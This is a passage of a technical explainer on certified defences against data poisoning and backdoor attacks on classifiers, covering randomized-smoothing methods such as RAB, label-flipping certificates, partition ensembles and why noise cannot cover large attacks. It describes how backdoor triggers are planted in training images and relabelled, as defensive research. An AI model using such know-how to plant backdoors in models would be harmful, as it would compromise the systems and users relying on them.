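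They raised the flip probability from 0.1 to 0.3 so that the two methods would have similar accuracy without an attack. Bagging classified at least 96.95% of the test digits correctly, so the networks in the older method must also have learned well from training sets with 30% of the pixels and labels flipped by the noise. This fits the inference that the original 100 images were a handicap, although clean test images also make the task easier.

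When the attacker poisoned 50 training images, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% and the older method had 0%. These figures are hard to compare because bagging certifies how many whole images the attacker can rewrite, while the older method certifies how many individual pixels and labels the attacker can change. Jia and colleagues converted the older method's number into images by dividing it by 785, for the 784 pixels and one label in each image, and rounding down. A prediction therefore had to withstand 39,250 changed pixels and labels to count as safe against 50 poisoned images.

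No training result could have reached those numbers. With a flip probability of 0.3 and 1,000 models all agreeing, the calculation for flipped pixels gives a radius of at most nine entries. Nine divided by 785 rounds down to zero, so the older method would have scored zero even against a single poisoned image. The comparison shows that smoothing individual pixels is useless against an attacker who replaces whole images, but Jia and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,163 test digits would have withstood two or nine changed pixels.

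Zhang and colleagues compared methods using the published figures instead of running this one again. The columns of their table give the percentage of training images that the attacker poisons, and the 36% appears under 0%, with zeros under 0.5% and 1%. Here the attacker may change one entry in each poisoned image and one pixel in the test image. With 100 training images, 1% is one image, so the attacker makes two changes in total, and Wang and colleagues certified 36% for two changes. The zero under 1% would be right for the full MNIST 1/7 training set, where 1% is 130 images and the attacker makes 131 changes.

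## What does Gaussian noise certify against backdoor patterns?

Gaussian noise works better against faint patterns than the flip noise that Wang and colleagues used, because its certificate depends on the size of the changes as well as their number. Weber and colleagues used Gaussian noise in RAB, their method for training models to resist backdoor attacks. They released it in 2020 and revised it for publication in 2023.

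RAB works as follows.

1. Add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every training image. Leave the labels as they are.
2. Train a model on this noisy copy.
3. Compute a hash of the file that contains the trained model. A hash function turns a file into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same file.
4. Use the hash as the seed of a random number generator, and draw one noise vector the size of an image, again with standard deviation σ. Store it with the model.
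5. Repeat the first four steps N times.
6. To label a test image, add each model's stored vector to the image and let that model vote on the result.
7. From the votes for the two leading labels, compute a lower bound on the winner's vote share and an upper bound on the runner-up's, and from these the certified radius.
8. If the radius is at least as large as the trigger that the user wants to guard against, return the winning label. Otherwise, decline to answer.

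### Why each model has its own test noise

The models are trained only on noisy images, so a clean test image differs from all their training data. Weber and colleagues found that the models label clean images poorly. Adding noise of the same strength as in training to the test image removes the mismatch.

The proof still holds because the base function can include hashing the trained model, using the hash to draw the noise vector, and adding that vector to the test image. If an attacker changes one training pixel, the model and its hash change, and the test noise becomes completely different. The proof covers this case because it doesn't restrict how the base function responds to its inputs.

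Weber and colleagues write that independent noise on the test image would have given a weaker bound, but their Gaussian theorem doesn't seem to imply this. The theorem compares two training sets on the same test image, so independent noise on that image would have the same distribution in both cases and would cancel out, as the untouched pixels do. The hash does have the practical advantage that a given model always gives the same answer to the same image.

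### The bound for r poisoned images

Suppose the attacker adds one pattern δ to r training images. The certificate then holds if

‖δ‖ < σ/(2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the lower bound on the winner's vote share and p_B the upper bound on the runner-up's. This is the general Gaussian radius divided by √r, so four times as many poisoned images halve the size of the trigger that the certificate covers.

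The certificate covers the same total amount of tampering whether or not the user knows r. Knowing r only lets the user convert this total into the size of a single trigger. Weber and colleagues present the factor as a gain because a user who knows more about the attacker can certify a larger pattern.

The number of models also limits the radius. With 1,000 models and a 0.1% chance of error, a unanimous vote gives a p_A of 0.9931 and a p_B of 0.0069, so the total radius can't exceed 2.46σ. The table applies this limit to σ = 0.5, the value Weber and colleagues used on MNIST.

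| Poisoned images | Largest trigger norm with 1,000 unanimous models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.12 |

At this setting, the certificate can cover a change of one pixel from black to white in one training image, but not in two, no matter how closely the models agree.

### The attacker's labels stay in place

RAB's certificate compares two smoothed predictions for a test image that contains the trigger.

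| | Prediction the user gets | Prediction it is guaranteed to equal |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the training images | present | absent |
| Attacker's labels in the training set | present | present |
| Pattern in the test image | present | present |

Only the first row differs, so the attacker gains nothing from having put the pattern into the training images. Weber and colleagues describe this as their goal. If the poisoned images already had the target label before the attack, removing the patterns restores the original training set, and the certificate covers everything the attacker did to it.

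If the attacker also changed the labels, removing the patterns still leaves a label-flipping attack. For example, an attacker might take a training set of 60 digits, six of each kind, mark six images of other digits with a pattern, and relabel them as 0. Without the patterns, twelve images are still labelled 0, and half of those labels are wrong. Models trained on this set may well classify other digits as 0, and the certificate does not limit that damage. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still be vulnerable to label flipping, and expected that covering both attacks would require substantial extensions of the two existing methods.

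The certificate also doesn't guarantee that a test image gets the same label with and without the pattern. A large enough pattern could hide the digit and change the label even if the training data were clean. Weber and colleagues' general theorem allows changes to the test image, but their Gaussian certificate keeps that image fixed.

Another limitation Weber and colleagues name is that the defender must know upper limits on the trigger's size and the number of poisoned images to certify a prediction against an attack. The defender must also control the training process, so RAB offers no protection against an attacker who interferes with training. A defender who wants only the practical benefit of noisy training, without a certificate, doesn't need the two limits.

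### Uniform noise

Weber and colleagues also derive a certificate for uniform noise, which adds to each pixel a random number drawn evenly from a range [a, b]. The possible noisy copies of each of the two training sets fill a box, and tampering shifts the box. All copies inside a box are equally likely, so both sets are equally likely to produce any given copy in the region where the boxes overlap, and only one of them can produce a copy outside it.

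The share of a box that lies in the overlap is a product with one factor, 1 − |δⱼ|/(b − a), for each changed pixel, or zero if the change exceeds the width of the range. In the worst case, all copies outside the overlap voted for the winner, and all the copies that replace them after tampering vote for the runner-up. The winner stays ahead if

(p_A − p_B)/2 > 1 − overlap.

Gaussian noise gives a better radius than uniform noise. Comparing the two at the same standard deviation of 0.5, for a trigger of norm 0.1 in six images, shows why. At that standard deviation, the uniform noise has a range about 1.73 wide.

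| Trigger of norm 0.1 in six images | Overlap | Vote share needed with two labels, uniform noise | Vote share needed, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed by 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Four pixels changed by 0.05 each | 0.495 | impossible | 0.69 |
| All 784 pixels changed by 0.0036 each | 0.00006 | impossible | 0.69 |

Even a unanimous vote wouldn't certify the second and third triggers, because the overlap is below one half. The uniform-noise certificate weakens when the attacker spreads a change over many pixels, while the Gaussian certificate depends only on the change's L2 norm. Weber and colleagues used Gaussian noise in all their experiments and left a proper comparison of noise types to future work.

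### The experiments on images

The main experiments used three image datasets with ten classes each: the full MNIST, CIFAR-10 (50,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and ImageNette (a subset of ImageNet with high-resolution photographs).

Weber and colleagues started from networks already trained on clean data and fine-tuned them, which means continuing their training on a small additional set. This set contained the poisoned images and made up 0.1% of the training data for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1% for ImageNette. They adjusted all the weights because earlier tests had shown that it is hard to implant a backdoor by fine-tuning only some of them. The certificates therefore cover only tampering with the fine-tuning set, and the user has to get the starting network from a source the attacker can't reach.

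The experiments used 1,000 models for MNIST, trained with a σ of 0.5. They used 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 and only 200 for ImageNette, both with a σ of 0.2. The vote bounds had a 0.1% chance of error.

They tested three triggers:

- a single changed pixel in the middle of the image
- four changed pixels
- a fixed pattern of random noise blended into the whole image.

All three triggers had an L2 norm of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the one-pixel trigger changes its pixel by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, and the four-pixel trigger changes each pixel by about 13. The blended trigger changes a typical MNIST pixel by slightly less than one step. The poisoned images had the labels "0" on MNIST, "airplane" on CIFAR-10 and "tench" (a fish) on ImageNette.

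Weber and colleagues added the trigger to the test images and kept only those on which it fooled an undefended model, so that model scores 0%. In the table, empirical accuracy is the share of these images that the RAB models labelled correctly, and certified accuracy is the share they labelled correctly with a sufficient certificate.

| Dataset | Trigger | Accuracy on clean images, undefended | Accuracy on clean images, RAB | Empirical accuracy, RAB | Certified accuracy, RAB |
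|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One pixel | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| MNIST | Four pixels | 92.7% | 92.6% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| MNIST | Blended | 92.9% | 92.6% | 39.6% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | One pixel | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four pixels | 59.4% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 60.5% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 24.1% |
| ImageNette | One pixel | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |
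| ImageNette | Four pixels | 93.7% | 91.5% | 38.4% | 12.6% |
| ImageNette | Blended | 94.8% | 91.8% | 29.9% | 9.2% |

The noise lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.7 percentage points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the shape of the trigger made almost no difference, as expected, since the certificate depends only on the trigger's norm. On ImageNette, the certified share was lower and varied more. Using only 200 models contributed to this, because even when all 200 agree, the vote share can only be proven to be at least 0.966.

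In the one-pixel attack on MNIST, 41.2% of the selected images got the right label, but only 23.5% also had a certificate large enough to cover the pattern. Another 17.7% withstood this attack without proof that they would withstand every other pattern of the same size. The remaining 58.8% didn't get the right label, even though the pattern was faint and each model had trained on its own noisy copy of the data.

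Weber and colleagues compared RAB's empirical accuracy with that of six defences that offer no guarantee, most of which look for suspicious training images and remove them. On CIFAR-10, RAB did better than all six against every trigger. They also write that it outperformed about half of them on MNIST and ImageNette, but in their results it won nine of eighteen comparisons on MNIST and only three on ImageNette. Neural Cleanse, the detector that other researchers later found to miss some triggers, reached 76.2% against the one-pixel trigger on MNIST and 69.9% on ImageNette, so a user who cares only about known attacks of this kind would have done better with it on both datasets.

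### How many images did the attacker poison?

Weber and colleagues give the number of poisoned images only as a percentage, 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. These are most plausibly percentages of the fine-tuning set. For MNIST, that set is 0.1% of the 60,000 training images, or 60 images, so the attacker would have poisoned six. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives two or three poisoned images out of 50. For ImageNette, the fine-tuning set is about 100 of roughly 10,000 training images, so the attacker would have poisoned about five.

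These counts determine how much agreement the certificate needs.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Total norm of the patterns | Lower bound on the vote share that is always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 or 3 | 0.14 or 0.17 | 0.76 or 0.81 |
| ImageNette | about 5 | about 0.22 | about 0.87 |

The thresholds are far lower than the 0.9938 that flip noise required for two changed pixels. The attack is small because the patterns are faint and only a handful of images contain them. If the user had trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, with the same pattern in 10% of them, the total norm would have been 0.1 × √6,000, or about 7.7. That is more than six times the largest radius that 1,000 models can certify with a σ of 0.5, so certified accuracy would have been zero.

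The published percentages may not cover all the poisoned images. RAB's algorithm divides the radius by √r before comparing it with the size of the trigger, but Weber and colleagues define certified accuracy using the undivided radius. If they computed the percentages from that definition, the percentages only guarantee safety against a total change of 0.1, which is one poisoned image. On MNIST, a vote share of 0.58 would then have been enough to certify a prediction.

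### What happens with less test noise or more training noise

Weber and colleagues measured the effect of the hash-seeded test noise by repeating the certification without it, using a σ of 0.2 and the blended trigger. This time they counted all test images, including those on which the attack had failed. Removing the noise reduced certified accuracy at small radii on ImageNette from about 80% to about 20%. The noise also helped on the other datasets, but less.

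Both versions use the same proof and the same strength of training noise. The whole loss occurs because models trained on noisy images label clean ones badly, so the right answer doesn't get a large majority.

Weber and colleagues use this result to criticize Wang and colleagues' direct use of randomized smoothing. However, the version they tested left out the noise that Wang and colleagues added to the test image by flipping its pixels. Weber and colleagues also say the earlier paper contained no evaluation, although it reported the 36% on MNIST 1/7.

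The 80% also depends heavily on the choice of test images. With the same trigger and the same σ, certified accuracy on ImageNette was 9.2% when Weber and colleagues counted only the images on which the attack had worked. The two figures may refer to somewhat different radii, but the selection must account for much of the gap. An image that a faint pattern can push into the wrong class was probably already hard to classify, and models trained on noisy data will often give it different labels.

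Weber and colleagues also varied σ. More noise lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones. At each σ, certified accuracy declined gradually as the radius grew, then dropped abruptly to zero at the radius certified by a unanimous vote, which is the largest any image can have.

### Nearest neighbours without sampling

Training hundreds of models takes a lot of compute, and estimating the vote share from them makes the certified radius smaller. For one simple kind of classifier, Weber and colleagues avoid both problems by calculating the vote share exactly.

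A K-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples and labels a test input by a majority vote among the K examples closest to it. It has no weights to train, so noise in the training data affects its predictions only by changing the distances to the test input. With Gaussian noise, the squared distance between a noisy training example and a fixed test input follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. The algorithm uses this distribution in three steps.

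1. Divide the possible distances into a fixed number of levels (200 in the experiments), and calculate the probability that each training example falls into each level.
2. For every example and level, calculate how likely it is that this example is the last of the K neighbours and that the neighbours have a given mix of labels. The noise is independent across examples, so the algorithm can build up these probabilities one example at a time.
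3. Add up the probabilities of all the mixes in which a given label wins. The sum is that label's exact vote share.

The result has no sampling error, so the certificate holds with certainty. A near-unanimous vote can also give a larger radius than sampling 1,000 models could certify. The running time grows with the square of the number of training examples and exponentially with the number of classes. Certifying one input with K = 3 took 2.5 seconds, two to three times faster than RAB with neural networks on MNIST and six to seven times faster on CIFAR-10.

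The method did well on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 e-mails, each described by 57 numbers. Accuracy on clean messages was 98.4%, and certified accuracy on successfully attacked messages ranged from 33.3% to 41.7%, depending on the trigger.

On images it did poorly, as Weber and colleagues had expected, because comparing raw pixels is too crude a way to recognise objects.

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images, with noise | Empirical accuracy | Certified accuracy |
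|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77.3% | 7.9–8.0% | 0.8–1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.8% | 4.8–4.9% | 1.6–1.8% |

Neural networks with estimated vote shares certified more than 23% on the same two datasets. Computing the vote share exactly helps little if the classifier rarely favours the right label.

### Why 23.5% is not a worse result than 36%

Wang and colleagues certified 36% on MNIST 1/7 with flip noise, and Weber and colleagues certified 23.5% on MNIST with Gaussian noise, but the two percentages measure different things.

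| | Flip noise, 36% | Gaussian noise, 23.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell ones from sevens | Tell ten digits apart |
| Training | From scratch on 100 black-and-white images | Fine-tuning on about 60 greyscale images |
| Tampering that the certificate covers | Any two changes to training pixels, training labels or test pixels | Patterns of norm 0.1, in about six training images if the radius includes the factor of √r |
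| Test images counted | All 1,000 | Only those on which the attack fooled an undefended model |

The last row alone would rule out a comparison, since the selection on ImageNette coincided with a fall from about 80% to 9.2%.

Gaussian noise and flip noise each certify against some changes that the other does not cover. Turning two training pixels from black to white is a change with a norm of 1.41, which exceeds the radius limit of 1.23 for 1,000 models with a σ of 0.5, so no prediction in the MNIST experiment with Gaussian noise could have been certified against the two-pixel changes that flip noise covers. Conversely, the flip-noise certificate allows only two changes, while the one-pixel trigger in six training images makes six and the blended trigger makes 4,704.

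## How do the guarantees differ when only labels are attacked?

RAB protects against changes to the training images but not to their labels. When the attacker can change only the labels, researchers have certified far larger attacks. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, by Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, gave the first certificate of this kind. On MNIST 1/7, it can guarantee the right label for 67% of the test digits against 1,000 flipped training labels. Wang and colleagues, who also protected the pixels, had guaranteed 36% against two changes.

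### A prediction that is a weighted sum of labels

The noise flips each training label with probability q and leaves the images unchanged. A user could find the vote share by training thousands of models on noisy labels, as in the earlier schemes. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by choosing a learner so simple that a formula can bound its vote share.

The learner works on features, a short list of numbers that summarises each image. The features must come from a source that the attacked labels cannot influence, such as a network trained on other data. Let X be the table of training features, with one row per image, and y the list of labels, each 0 or 1. Training fits a linear function to the labels by least squares, with a penalty λ on large coefficients. For a test image with features h, the trained function gives the score

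α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ, where α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h.

The prediction is 1 if the score is at least ½, and 0 otherwise.

The weights αᵢ depend on the images but not on the labels, so flipping label i moves the score by αᵢ whatever the other labels are. In an ordinary neural network, the effect of a flip depends on the other labels, because each flipped label alters the course of training.

Suppose there are only four training images, all labelled 1, with weights of 0.38, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14, so the score without noise is 1. If each label flips independently with probability q = 0.1, we can list all 16 possible sets of noisy labels and find that the score drops below ½ with probability 2.8%. Label 1 therefore gets 97.2% of the vote, which is enough to certify the prediction against one flipped label.

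With 13,007 labels, nobody can list the noisy copies. But the score is a sum of independent random terms, and the Chernoff inequality bounds the probability that such a sum is small. For any positive number t,

P(score ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) · E[e^(−tα₁y₁)] · … · E[e^(−tαₙyₙ)].

Each factor is an average over two cases, flipped and not flipped. The algorithm searches for the t that makes the bound smallest, then puts the resulting vote share into the Kullback–Leibler formula for the radius. In the four-label example, the bound is 17% and the true value is 2.8%, so the method may certify a smaller radius than necessary, but never one that is too large.

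The method draws no samples, so its certificates hold with certainty rather than with 99.9% confidence. It takes about as long as ordinary prediction, plus time that grows in proportion to the number of training labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ using an estimate of the noise in the received labels, so an attacker who flips labels also changes λ and therefore every weight. This slightly weakens the guarantee, because the proof assumes fixed weights. Choosing λ without looking at the labels would make the guarantee strict.

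### How many flipped labels do the predictions withstand?

On MNIST 1/7, the smoothed classifier was 94.5% accurate without an attack, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. The table shows certified accuracy at two noise levels, and how the undefended network performed under actual label-flipping attacks.

| Flipped labels | Share of all labels | Certified accuracy, q = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, q = 0.475 | Undefended network under attack |
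|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 94.0% | 72.9% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 89.2% | 71.2% | 91.6% |
| 500 | 3.8% | 74.7% | 68.7% | 46.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 57.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| 2,000 | 15.4% | 40.9% | 63.8% | 0.7% |

The 40.9% in the last row is worse than the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts "1", which would be right about half the time however many training labels were flipped. Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attacks rudimentary, so a better attacker could probably lower the numbers in the last column.

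The other datasets tolerated smaller shares of flipped labels.

| Dataset | Classes | Training labels | Flipped labels | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 2 | 1,800 | 23 (1.3%) | 81.3% |
| Dogfish | 2 | 1,800 | 100 (5.6%) | 51.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 25,000 | 100 (0.4%) | 53.9% |
| Full MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 100 (0.17%) | 52.1% |
| Full MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 500 (0.8%) | 20.1% |
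| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 175 (0.35%) | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 400 (0.8%) | 12.0% |

On Dogfish, attacks that flipped at most 23 labels for each test image changed more than 99% of the undefended network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, with up to 427 flips, certified accuracy stayed above the 10% expected from guessing.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier by flipping the labels that moved the score furthest towards the wrong answer. On MNIST 1/7, accuracy under this attack was less than ten percentage points above the certified accuracy, so the certificates are fairly close to what this classifier can withstand.

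These radii depend on calculating the vote share instead of sampling it. The best Dogfish results used a q of 0.0001, at which about 84% of the noisy copies contain no flipped label. Certifying 23 flips requires a losing share below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had to use a high-precision arithmetic library to compute such numbers. With 10,000 sampled models, a user could not have certified even one flip, because that requires a losing share below 0.00005 and a unanimous vote would only show that it is below 0.0007. On MNIST 1/7 with a q of 0.3, the same unanimous vote would certify at most 14 flips.

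### Do the clean images explain the difference?

The larger radii are only partly due to there being much less to protect, with one label per MNIST image but 784 pixels. Entries that the attacker leaves alone drop out of the proof, so having fewer noisy entries helps only if it makes the models agree more.

When Jia and colleagues reran Wang and colleagues' scheme as a baseline for bagging, they flipped 30% of all pixels and labels, yet the networks apparently still learned to tell ones from sevens. Pixel noise may therefore not have been the main obstacle on these digits. The rerun used only 1,000 models, which limited the scheme's radius to at most nine entries.

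The unit of measurement also matters, because an attacker who can flip 1,000 labels can mislabel 1,000 images, while one who can change 1,000 pixels can rewrite only one image and part of another.

Another advantage is that the learner can analyze the images before it sees any labels. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, tested an extreme case of this on MNIST 1/7. They first sorted the unlabelled training images into two clusters by similarity. They then used the labels only to decide, by a vote of all 13,007, which cluster contained the ones and which the sevens. The resulting classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the training set.

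This works because ones and sevens form two clear clusters, which few real datasets do. But Levine and Feizi also found a large benefit on CIFAR-10. They used a partition ensemble, which divides the labels among many models so that each flipped label can affect only one vote. They used 1,000 models with 50 labels each. The ensemble was 44.5% accurate when each model also saw only its own 50 images, and 89.0% accurate when all the models used features learned from the full set of unlabelled images. The second version also certified at least half of the test images against 392 flips. The two versions used different networks, so clean images may not account for the whole gain.

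The advantage disappears if the attacker can alter images, because changing one training image changes the feature table X and can therefore change every weight αᵢ, while flipping a label changes none of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method also covers attacks that alter images and leave the labels correct, but their proof doesn't support this. They reason that changing an image so that it no longer matches its label is equivalent to changing the label so that it no longer matches the image.

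### Is label noise more costly when there are many classes?

The label is the learner's only information about what an image shows, so noise that hides it could do more harm than noise on one pixel among hundreds, especially when there are many classes.

A given vote share certifies fewer label flips when there are more classes, because the noise is then less likely to produce any particular wrong label. With q = 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler formula gives about 45% as many certified flips for ten classes as for two at the same vote share.

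The best noise levels also fit this concern. On MNIST 1/7, Rosenfeld and colleagues got useful certificates when the noise flipped 30% to 47.5% of the labels. The best noise level q was between 0.0125 and 0.05 on the full MNIST and 0.012 on CIFAR-10. They report that high noise made predictions on CIFAR-10 little better than chance. Moderate noise mainly weakened the majorities behind the predictions. Raising q from 0.012 to 0.1 lowered certified accuracy from 71.8% to 70.4% against one flip and from 44.9% to 30.2% against 200 flips.

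However, the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because Dogfish has two classes yet needed the least noise of all for larger attacks. The full MNIST experiment was also at a disadvantage because its features were 30 numbers extracted from the pixels by a standard statistical method, not the output of a trained network. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the more easily a few flipped labels can change a classifier, the less noise it should get. This fits both Dogfish and full MNIST better than the number of classes does.

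Good features can make up for a shortage of labels. The individual models in Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 ensemble averaged 75.8% accuracy with 50 labels each for ten classes.

Labels are much scarcer in graph datasets, where the task is to classify the nodes of a network and only some nodes have labels. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the labels of Cora-ML, a dataset with seven classes, among 80 models. Accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for one model with all the labels. They then generated extra labels for each model, first by spreading its few labels to neighbouring nodes and then by adding the model's own most confident predictions. They report that this consistently improved the guarantees. As on CIFAR-10, unlabelled data that the attacker couldn't change partly substituted for labels.

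### Counting the flips exactly

If each label makes a fixed contribution to the score, a user can find the certified radius without adding noise. The worst attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first. In the four-label example, the first flip lowers the score from 1 to 0.62 and the second lowers it to 0.34, so the prediction withstands exactly one flip.

Sabanayagam and colleagues looked for exact counts for neural networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). They used the result that an infinitely wide network behaves like a support vector machine, a classifier that compares a test input with the training examples. Finding the worst set of label flips was still a hard optimisation problem, because the weights of the training examples depend on the labels. The method was practical only for a few hundred training examples.

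Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) removed this obstacle in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*. They proved that if the penalty for misclassified training examples is small enough, the support vector machine gives every example the same weight, whatever its label. The score is then a sum of fixed contributions, and sorting them gives the exact radius. The same approach works for kernel regression, which generalises the least-squares method. On CIFAR-10, a single classifier trained on all the labels had non-trivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. The smoothed linear classifier had stayed above chance up to 427 flips.

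The certificate is exact for the support vector machine or kernel regression itself, which a user could deploy directly. For a network of finite width, it is an approximation that improves as the network gets wider.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also improved the certificates for partition ensembles. The usual proof assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. They instead calculate how many flips each model's vote can withstand, then find the fewest total flips that would overturn the majority. They tested three kinds of model in these ensembles, including the smoothed linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Using the flip counts raised certified accuracy substantially for all three, as long as the number of models was not too large. But a single smoothed classifier trained on all the labels still certified more than an ensemble of smoothed classifiers.

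Their description of the smoothed version gives the two-class formula for the radius, even though CIFAR-10 has ten classes. If they used that formula in the experiment, the radii for this kind of model are too large by a factor of about 2.2 when q is 0.1.

The published numerical gains are for kernel regression. The table shows the number of label flips that at least half of the correctly classified test images withstand.

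| Dataset | Few models | Many models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips with 10 models | 173 flips with 1,000 models |
| MNIST | 356 flips with 12 models | 82 flips with 1,200 models |

On CIFAR-10, the small ensemble certified 26.5% more flips with a hundredth as many models. Levine and Feizi had already reached higher totals, 392 flips on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST, with other models and much larger ensembles. The small ensemble mainly saves computation, because a user no longer has to train a thousand models to get a guarantee against a few hundred flipped labels.

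## Why can the noise not be made large enough to cover a realistic attack?

Most backdoor attacks change images as well as labels, so the large radii for flipped labels don't cover them. For changes to images, the Gaussian certificate's radius grows in proportion to the noise level σ, so a user could try to cover a larger attack by adding more noise. The amount needed depends on how many images the attacker poisons, because the radius limits the combined change to all of them.

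### One budget for the whole training set

With a σ of 0.5 and 1,000 models that all agree, the certified radius is about 1.23 at 99.9% confidence. The guarantee therefore covers an attack only if its squared changes to all pixels in all training images add up to less than about 1.5.

If the attacker poisons 600 images, 1% of the MNIST training set, and changes them all equally, each change can have a squared norm of 1.5/600 = 0.0025, or a norm of 0.05. That is enough to shift a single pixel by 13 of the 255 brightness steps. Spread evenly over all 784 pixels, the change is less than half a step per pixel, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

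To cover an attack, the noise level must be at least the attack's total norm divided by 2.46, the value of Φ⁻¹ for 1,000 unanimous votes.

| Trigger, changed fully from black to white | Poisoned images | Total norm | Smallest σ that can cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| One pixel | 6 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| One pixel | 60 (0.1% of MNIST) | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| One pixel | 600 (1%) | 24.5 | 9.9 |
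| Two-by-two patch | 600 (1%) | 49 | 20 |
| Two-by-two patch | 6,000 (10%) | 155 | 63 |

Training ten times as many models would help only a little. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the 9.9 in the fourth row falls to 7.7.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) states the same relationship in general form. To cover the same attacks as the paper's own method, RAB would need a σ proportional to the change in each image times the square root of the number of poisoned images, which "would destroy predictive performance". In the paper's backdoor experiment on MNIST 1/7, the attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by a norm of up to 1. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once the attacker could poison more than 65 images (0.5% of the training set). Covering 65 such images would take a σ of at least 2.5, even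 with 10,000 unanimous votes.

### What noise of this size does to a digit

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with a σ of 10 is ten times the difference between black and white. Someone who sees one noisy pixel and guesses whether it was black or white will be right 52% of the time, compared with 84% when σ is 0.5.

A whole digit is easier to recognise because it has many pixels. Suppose an image of a 1 and an image of a 7 differ in 100 pixels, each black in one image and white in the other, so their L2 distance is 10. At a σ of 10, a viewer who knew both clean images and only had to say which one the noise had been added to would be right 69% of the time. The certificate in the fourth row of the table requires the models to agree more than 99% of the time.

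RAB adds this noise to the test image as well as the training images, and that alone rules out large radii. If the noise on the test image behaves like independent noise, the same vote share also certifies changes to the test image, with the same radius. If the 1 and the 7 both had a radius above 5, the image halfway between them would lie within both radii and would have to get both labels, which is impossible. At least one of them must therefore have a radius of 5 or less, which covers one fully changed pixel in at most 24 training images.

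This limit holds for every σ, every learner and any number of models. Even an all-black image and an all-white one are only 28 apart, so at least one of them has a radius of at most 14. Covering 600 poisoned images takes a radius of 24.5. So when training and test images get equal noise, no amount of it can certify two test images with different labels against such an attack.

The argument also applies to the flip noise that Wang and colleagues used, since their certificate covers the pixels of the test image too. Adding a one-pixel backdoor to 130 training images of MNIST 1/7 and relabelling them takes 261 changes, including the pixel changed in the test image. To certify both a 1 and a 7 against that many changes, the two images would have to differ in more than 522 of their 784 pixels.

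### How much can a learner average out?

A user can avoid this limit by adding less noise to the test image, or none. The certificate for the training data remains valid, and accuracy then depends on how much a learner can still extract from the noisy training set.

MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. If a learner averages 6,000 images whose pixels have noise with a standard deviation σ of 10, the noise in each pixel of the average falls to 10/√6,000, or about 0.13, so the average 7 is still legible. A learner that only compares a clean test image with the ten average digits could therefore work despite this noise, at least on easy pairs such as ones and sevens.

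Averaging works much less well for combinations of pixels. To learn that two pixels tend to be white together, a learner has to estimate the average of their product. In a single noisy image, the noise changes this product by about σ², which is 100 when σ is 10. Averaging over 6,000 images leaves an error of 1.3, which is larger than the product's range of 0 to 1. With a σ of 0.5, the error would be below 0.01.

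Neural networks rely on such combinations to recognise strokes and shapes, so they would lose most of their advantage over comparing averages. The loss would be greater for photographs, because the average of thousands of dog pictures is a blur. The calculation therefore supports Rose and Oprea's judgement for networks, though it may be too pessimistic for very simple learners on very simple images.

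Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem if the attacker poisons a fixed share of it. With ten times as many training images, ten times as many are poisoned, so σ has to grow by a factor of √10. Averaging over ten times as many images cancels this factor, so the average digit is as noisy as before. The error in the products depends on σ², which grows by a factor of 10, so it is still √10 times larger after averaging.

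A small training set has the opposite problem, because it has too few images to average out the noise. RAB's fine-tuning set for MNIST contains about six images of each digit. Covering an attack that fully changes one pixel in six of the 60 images takes noise with a σ of 1, and averaging the six images of a digit still leaves an error of 0.4 in every pixel.

### More noise helps only while the models still agree

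The radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(p), so doubling σ doubles the radius only if the vote share p stays the same. If the share starts at 0.993, doubling the noise increases the radius only if the share stays above 0.89.

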